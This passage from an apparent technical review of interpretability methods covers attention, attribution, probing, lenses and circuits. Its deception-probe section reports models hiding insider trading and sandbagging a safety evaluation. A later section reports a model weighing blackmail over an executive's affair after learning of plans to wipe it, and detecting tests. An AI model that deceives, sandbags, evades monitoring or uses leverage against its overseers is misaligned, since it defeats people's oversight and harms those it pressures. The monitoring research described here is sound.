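Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections. First, Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. A model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others. Second, the original explanation is not false just because another one exists. A review in the IMDB data averages 179 words, and many combinations of 179 weights can produce the same single number.

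To meet their first objection, they trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though less dramatically. On IMDB, one imitator's attention differed substantially from the original's, but its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average. They then gave the attention weights of both models to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. On IMDB, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter that the imitator's lacked. On a dataset of anaemia cases, however, the classifier did equally well with either set of weights.

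Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the datasets were unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's output, because a model could do about as well on them without learned attention. On news articles from AG News, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned attention.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both teams found that a model can often reach the same prediction with quite different attention, which is strong evidence against treating a high weight as proof that a word caused the output. But the guided classifier is good evidence that learned weights are usually not arbitrary. Later results suggest that how easy it is to find alternative weights depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that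 Wiegreffe and Pinter's procedure failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), changing the training objective made alternative weights harder to find.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate was mostly about simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism. A Transformer has many heads in many layers, which raises two further problems.

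An attention head can give a large weight to a position and still copy almost nothing from it. Norm-based analysis therefore multiplies each weight by the length of the transformed vector x(j)W that it applies to. If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token, whose transformed vector has a length of 0.1, that token contributes 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on "Eiffel", with a vector of length 2, contributes 0.4. Luo and Specia note that, by this measure, heads rely less on frequent words and special markers than on other tokens.

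The other problem is that, above the first layer, each position already contains information from others. Attention rollout deals with this by combining the layers. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix A of attention weights, mixes that equally with the identity matrix I to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the results:

rollout = ½(A(L) + I) · … · ½(A(1) + I)

If a text has two tokens and the second gives the first an attention weight of 0.6 in each of two layers, mixing reduces that weight to 0.3 per layer. The first token's total share is then 0.3 from the upper layer plus 0.7 × 0.3 from the lower one, or 0.51. Rollout takes little compute, but it ignores the MLP layers and the lengths of the vectors.

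In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared rollout with integrated gradients and SHAP on DistilBERT, a small Transformer trained to classify sentences from film reviews. Rollout often highlighted punctuation and the marker at the start of the input, while integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful". Kancharla concluded that integrated gradients is more faithful. But Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, so the comparison is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

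### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common interpretations of attribution scores are unreliable for a large class of methods: that a positive score means more of the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means the feature doesn't matter. The class includes every method that is both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

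In a model with one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the score is 1. Between the two, the output may rise steadily, or it may rise to 2 halfway and then fall to 1. In the second case, increasing the feature further could lower the output, yet the score is the same as in the first.

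The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which moderately large neural networks can do. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether the output is rising or falling, or whether the model is sensitive or insensitive.

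This is a worst-case result, and it might not apply to trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

None of the experiments used text, and the theorem does not apply to every use of attribution in language models. It applies most directly to integrated gradients on embeddings, which are continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a feature that records only whether a word is present has two. In practice, attributions for words can still mislead in the same way. The Shapley value of "bad" was 0.05, although removing the word changed the probability by 0.50.

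The theorem leaves several options open. All the common methods give correct answers for linear models, and a plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. A user can also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which works for any model whose output cannot change too abruptly. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but many questions about text are much narrower. To find out whether an answer would change without one particular sentence, a user can delete the sentence and run the model again.

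### Long prompts and generated answers

When a model writes a whole reply, there is no single probability to explain. A common solution is to use the log-probability of the complete reply y to the prompt x:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1)), summed over the tokens t of the reply

One can alter the prompt and measure how much less likely the original reply becomes. This keeps the reply fixed, which can hide indirect effects. Suppose the model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris, the capital of France". Once the reply contains "Paris", the word "France" may be almost certain whatever the prompt says. Removing "Eiffel Tower" from the prompt would then hardly affect the probability of "France", even though the model would not have written "Paris" without it.

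The alternative is to let the model write a new reply to each altered prompt. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, does this with a method modelled on LIME, which removes words from the prompt, measures the distance in meaning between each new reply and the original, and fits a linear model to these distances. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so Dehghani could apply it to closed models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5. A high score shows that a word changed the reply, but not whether it made the reply more accurate, more polite or longer. The evidence that the scores are reliable is limited, since some of the tests used only one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", and the stability test used ten.

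Long prompts make joint effects more important, because the evidence for an answer may be spread over several passages or appear more than once. If a document states the same fact twice, removing either statement changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Shapley values divide the credit between them, but the scores do not show that each statement could replace the other. To show this, a method must also score combinations, and a prompt with 1,000 sentences has 499,500 pairs. SPEX, published in 2025, assumes that only a few combinations have much effect and uses signal-processing techniques to find them from a limited number of altered prompts. It can handle inputs with around 1,000 parts, but its assumption fails if a model's answer depends on very many small combinations.

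### Attributing an output to training examples

Attribution can also point to the training documents that made "Paris" likely. The direct test would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If a document d received slightly more weight in training, the change in an output m, per unit of extra weight, would be approximately

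influence(d) = −∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(d) is the gradient of the training loss on the document and ∇m is the gradient of the output, both with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, which training sets to 5, the average of 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on each number is half the squared error, the influence of the 9 on the parameter is 4 per unit of weight. Removing the 9 takes away a third of the total weight, so the formula predicts that the parameter will drop by 1.33, to 3.67. Retraining without the 9 would give 3, the average of 2 and 4. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the drop, because it is exact only for tiny changes in weight. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum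 of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before that point.

The main practical obstacle is the size of H, which would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues (2023) replaced H with an approximation that takes much less computation to invert, and computed influences for models of up to that size. In the larger models, the most influential documents tended to be related to the output in meaning, while in smaller ones they often just shared words with it. A document's influence dropped sharply if it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order to the prompt and its completion.

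TracIn avoids H. As Kancharla describes it, the method estimates a document's influence by tracking how the document affected the parameters during training, so it requires records that developers often don't publish. Influence functions use the final parameters instead of these records, but they also need the training documents, which most companies don't release either. Outsiders can therefore attribute outputs to the prompt for many more models than they can to the training data.

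## Reading information from internal states

Attribution scores show which words of the prompt raised the probability of "Paris", but not what information the model computed from them. For example, the vector at "Tower" in a middle layer might contain the information that the tower is in France. The two main ways to check are to train a probe to predict the country from the vector and to use the model's output layer to turn the vector into words.

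### What a probe can show

A linear probe takes a vector h and computes a probability for each possible label:

P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

For each label, the matrix A has one row and b has one number. To train a probe for countries, a researcher runs the model on sentences about many landmarks and saves the vector at the last token of each landmark's name, along with the correct country. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on vectors not used in training.

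High probe accuracy on its own supports only the claim that the vector contains the information. It does not establish that the information is easy to extract or that the model uses it.

It is easy to show that information is present in a model's internal states, because the probe only has to beat a rule that always guesses the most common label. But this means little, because a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. By this standard, even the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" contain the country, since a probe could memorize a list of landmarks and their countries.

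Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe memorises. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

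| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because its vectors are easier to match to specific words.

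Control tasks have two weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the probe's best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. A high score on the control task therefore reflects the vectors as well as the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). A simpler safeguard for the landmark probe is to test it only on landmarks absent from its training data, where memorised names don't help.

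### Testing whether the model uses the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing information and measuring the damage. If w is the direction along which a probe reads a property, one can delete that direction from the vector:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

After one deletion, another probe may still find the property along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a new probe after each deletion until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

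"Amnesic Probing" deleted information from BERT's final vectors. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94 per cent of the time before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
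| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify where phrases begin from BERT's internal states, but deleting this information did not generally make word prediction worse. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it did in training, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model uses phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. Across the properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deletion reduced prediction accuracy.

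The method can remove too much, as the row for syntactic role shows. Removing this property took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, leaving little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. In their results for syntactic role and the 45 tags, random deletions did more damage than deleting the property, so these results give no evidence that BERT uses either.

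They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also deletes a small number of directions and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. With mean projection, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 79 per cent for syntactic role, 65 per cent for the 45 tags and 87 per cent for the 12 tags, while random deletions barely lowered it. When the researchers supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose to about 97 per cent, so the missing labels can account for the drop.

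BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggest. For syntactic role, the loss is 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original experiment. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the deletion method. Even when deleting a property does no harm, the model may still use it, because these methods leave nonlinear information in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that deletion tests only whether a behaviour needs the information. To test whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, researchers have to insert different information and check whether the output changes to match.

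### The board inside an Othello model

In experiments on the board game Othello, researchers changed the information in a model's internal states. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to propose legal moves almost every time. It might have done so by learning which moves tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the board.

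The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, but probes with a hidden layer misclassified only about 2 per cent. This result could mean that the model had computed the state of the board, or that the more powerful probe had computed it from the list of moves. To test this, the researchers altered the model's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. The model's predicted moves changed to those that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it, which showed that the model used the information the probe had found.

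Luo and Specia cite the study as evidence of nonlinear representations. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Suppose we write +1 for black and −1 for white, +1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then

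colour of disc = owner of disc × player to move

In Othello, a piece's colour can be worked out from whose turn it is and whether the piece belongs to that player. If a model stores these two factors along separate directions, no linear probe can get the colour right in all four combinations, because it can add the factors but not multiply them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The first linear probes of an Othello-playing model failed because the researchers labelled pieces by colour instead of by whether they belonged to the player to move. Nanda and colleagues used the second kind of label, and could change the model's moves by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to its activations. A linear probe that fails is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

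### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers can check every label in Othello against the rules, but it is much harder to label whether a model is being deceptive. A probe that works on the training examples may also have learned something other than the intended property. For example, a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" could do well by detecting whether the place names belong together. It would then get "Paris is not in Italy" wrong.

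Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested how well such probes transfer in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on simple examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, and applied them to more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. A deceptive response scored higher than an honest one with a probability of 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the test set. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

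These results are strong, but the probe would still produce many false alarms where deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, it would catch about 97 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not consider the probe's performance good enough for a robust defence.

*Liars' Bench* (2025) contains more than 70,000 lies and honest responses from four open models, and it varies both the reason for lying and what the lie is about. Existing detection methods, including ones that read activations, consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially those that a reader could not recognise from the transcript alone. Probes for deception can transfer to some new situations, but success on one set of lies doesn't show that a probe detects lying in general.

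### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

A probe can only find properties that a researcher thought to look for. The logit lens, which He and colleagues used on the Eiffel Tower prompt in Ministral-3-8B, needs no labels. It applies the model's final layer normalisation LN and unembedding matrix E to the vector x at any layer:

p = softmax(E · LN(x))

The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector near the end already resembles the final one.

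The logit lens can give misleading results for earlier layers because the model may store the same information along different directions at different depths. Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers, and "Paris" is (1, 0) in the unembedding matrix. If a middle layer stores "Paris" as (0, 1) and later layers turn this into (1, 0), the lens gives "Paris" a score of zero in the middle layer. So although "Paris" first appears at layer 25 in Ministral, earlier vectors may already have contained it in another form.

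The tuned lens corrects for such changes with a learned matrix A(l) and offset b(l) for each layer:

p = softmax(E · LN(A(l) x + b(l)))

Training makes p as close as possible to the model's actual output. In the invented example, A(l) could learn to swap the two numbers. This correction helps show how early the answer can be predicted, but it can hide the intermediate steps. If the prompt asks for the colour of a planet, training favours a tuned lens that reports "red" rather than the intermediate step "Mars".

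Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. On a prompt with "Mars" as an unstated step, the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the model. The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" at first and "Mars" only in later layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of its offset b(l), which is the same for every input.

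### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a lens based on cause and effect instead of prediction. They measure how a tiny change in the vector x at layer l and position t would change the final vector at that position and all later ones, and average over positions and 1,000 text sequences:

J(l) = average of ∂x(L, t′) / ∂x(l, t), for all t′ ≥ t

p = softmax(E · LN(J(l) x))

Averaging matters because it shows what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one particular text. In tests where the intermediate steps were known, this Jacobian lens revealed them more often than either of the other lenses.

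The lens also gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at every layer, so researchers can test whether the model uses the information it represents. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers. Exchanging the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, while leaving the rest of each vector unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, the exchange produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

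The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so changing them should affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also represented the unstated steps by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each average into a part made up of lens directions, which held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Exchanging the lens part changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Exchanging the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's lens directions at their original values. This is good evidence that the lens identifies the directions that matter for these answers.

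Whether a model uses information that can be read from its internal states depends on the task as well as on the information. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to continue the passage or name a famous author who wrote in the same language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

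Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed, while accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to nearly zero at the heaviest setting. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps.

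The researchers compare these results to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when a limited shared workspace makes it available to many processes in the brain. In the model, about 25 word directions are active at a time, and many computations can use them. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and Hugging Face's commentary on the work, *J-Space*, also states that the results do not settle that question.

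The findings are incomplete. Swapping one concept for another worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The trials covered 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language, and swapping worked poorly for numbers. The lens gives noisy results in the first third of the model and can show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". For safety monitoring, the lens did reveal words such as "fake" when the model seemed to recognise a test, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that it would catch every harmful plan. A well-practised behaviour might bypass these directions, as continuing the Spanish passage did.

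### Descriptions in sentences

A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a vector about how many legs a spider has or from one about eight spiders. Several methods therefore produce sentences instead.

Patchscopes, published in 2024, has the model describe its own vector. A researcher copies the vector at "Tower" from the original run and inserts it in place of a placeholder word in a second prompt, which contains a few examples of names followed by descriptions. The model then describes whatever the vector represents. However, if it writes "a landmark in Paris", the vector may have contained only the tower's identity, and the model may have looked up the location during the second run.

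Later methods train a separate model to answer questions about activations, or train two models together. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes an activation vector in words and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. A description that leaves out important content makes the vector harder to rebuild. But the two models can also adapt to each other, so that a false statement becomes a code that helps the second model rebuild the vector.

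Gurnee and colleagues try to prevent this with an "oracle lens", for which they first train the model that rebuilds the vector and then keep it fixed. They tested it on a scenario in which a model learns of plans to wipe it and of an executive's affair. At the sign-off of one email, the oracle lens produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him", where the Jacobian lens had shown only "black". On ordinary replies by Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted on average for 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, after rescaling, so even a fluent and accurate description can leave out most of what a vector contains.

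## Tracing a behaviour to model components

To find which attention heads and MLP layers turn the prompt into "Paris", researchers change the activation of one component at a time, since finding "France" in the vector at "Tower" does not identify them. If the output changes, that component is a cause of it. Most of these experiments use activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run.

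A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it from a normal run, called an ablation, destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if restoring its normal activation brings the behaviour back in a run that had lost it. The two tests can disagree, for example when two heads, A and B, both help to produce "Paris".

| | Remove A from a normal run | Restore A in a damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | "Paris" survives | "Paris" returns |
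| The model needs both heads | "Paris" disappears | "Paris" does not return |

Removing heads one at a time would miss pairs that can replace each other, and restoring them one at a time would miss pairs that only work together.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tests sufficiency. It needs three runs of the model, shown here with invented probabilities for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

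1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researcher saves every activation. "Paris" gets a probability of 0.90.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower". The probability falls to 0.10.
3. In the restored run, the embeddings are just as noisy, but the researcher resets one activation to its clean value, such as the vector at "Tower" in a middle layer. Later layers compute from there, and the probability rises to 0.60.

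Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50

The second effect is called indirect because it measures how much the subject influences the answer through the restored activation. The indirect effects of different activations do not add up to the total. For example, the vectors at "Tower" in two neighbouring layers are nearly the same, so restoring either might recover 0.50. Restoring the final vector at "of" always recovers the full 0.80, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

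Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27 per cent. Restoring single vectors had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as one would expect, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The average indirect effect at the last subject token peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15 of 48. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

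In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the last subject token but held the MLP layers there at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. There was no such contrast when they held the attention blocks at their corrupted values instead. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

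They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peak layers differed. Individual prompts did not always follow the average. When GPT-2 XL recalled that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### How the set-up changes the trace

The noise has to be strong. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Noise of only one standard deviation barely affected the answer, so restoring any activation could recover little.

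In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting the prompt with noise to replacing its subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, where it no longer stood out.

Part of this difference may arise because noise removes much of the model's information about the subject, while replacement removes only what distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum and preserves the information that the subject is a famous landmark. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. However, they do not dismiss results obtained with noise, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement, not noise, gave the sharper peak.

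The result also depends on how many layers are restored at once. Restoring a single MLP output had a negligible effect in most cases, so Meng and colleagues restored windows of ten consecutive layers, and the 6.6 points come from such a window. Zhang and Nanda found that, at the peak, restoring three, five and ten layers together had 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effect of restoring the same layers separately, respectively. Middle MLP layers therefore seem to work together, and the trace does not show that any one of them stores the fact.

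The results also depend on how success is measured. Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject and used windows of five layers. When they measured the probability of the answer, the effects at the last subject token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens. When they measured the logit difference between the two answers, the ratio was 1.22. They recommend the logit difference, partly because a probability cannot fall below zero. If corruption has already brought the probability of "Paris" close to zero, a component that works against "Paris" can barely lower it further and is therefore hard to detect.

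The general location of the effect is well supported because it recurs across models, but how sharply the effect is localized depends heavily on the method. This evidence does not establish whether the same location is also the best place to edit a fact.

### A circuit for choosing a name

A causal trace scores individual places in the model but doesn't show how they work together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". One way to solve it is to list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

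The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes one name about 35 times as likely as the other.

Ordinary activation patching could not show which heads act on which. Suppose changing head A's output lowers the logit difference by 3, of which 1 comes from A's own contribution to the final vector and 2 from a later head, B, reacting to the change. Activation patching gives only the total of 3. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which measures the direct effect separately.

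1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, and save both sets of activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output taken from the other prompt, and hold every other head at its original output so that B cannot react.
3. Recompute the MLP layers and normalisation, and measure the logit difference, which in this example falls by 1.

To measure the direct path from component A to a later component B, researchers compute the input B would have received after a change to A. They then give B that input in a further run and let everything after B respond normally. A path is direct if it passes through no other attention head, though it may pass through MLP layers.

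Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
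| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and register the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Register the repetition by attending to "went", the token after the first "John" |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Copy information about "John" from the token before, which the induction heads use |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

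Path patching from each head to the output revealed the name movers and their negative counterparts. The name movers gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's copying matrix to vectors for individual names. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

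Next they looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". These heads pass on which name appeared twice and where it first appeared. By patching in outputs from prompts in which one or both pieces of information were wrong, the researchers found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Each variable is 1 if the information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is unrelated. Position matters more, so the information mainly steers the name movers away from a place in the sentence rather than from the word "John". Path patching one step further back led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, which supply most of the position information.

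The account omits the MLP layers, which the researchers left in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers made the model unable to do the task.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Mentioning "John" a third time instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

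### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues first asked whether the circuit alone can do the task. They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output over prompts with three unrelated names. This removes information that varies between the prompts, such as which name a head is copying, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit. The test of faithfulness is whether

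|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out components the model uses. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads made up for the loss. Some copied "Mary" more strongly, while the negative name movers reduced its logit less. A component may therefore contribute in the normal run even if removing it changes little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model works with parts missing because it was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, but they did not test this or establish whether other tasks show such compensation.

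Compensation is the reason for the second test, completeness. If the circuit includes the backups, it should respond to damage as the full model does. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Random sets and whole classes of heads passed. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The full model thus has ways to do the task that the circuit lacks.

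The third test, minimality, asks whether each head v in the circuit is needed. It passes if, for some set K of other heads,

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Every head changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low bar, and the backups mattered least.

The tests are more informative together than alone. A simpler circuit of only 13 heads, with none of the backup or negative name movers, differed from the full model by only 0.1. Removing whole classes of heads showed that this circuit was incomplete, although it would seem the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone.

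### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took extensive manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for the connections that matter. Researchers still have to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the level of detail, and work out what each component does.

Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph in which an edge carries one component's output to another's input. It starts with the full graph M, works back from the output and tests one edge at a time, replacing what the edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. If H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

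D(M, H without the edge) − D(M, H) < τ

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the remaining graph's predictions differ from the original model's. τ is a threshold the researcher sets, and a higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

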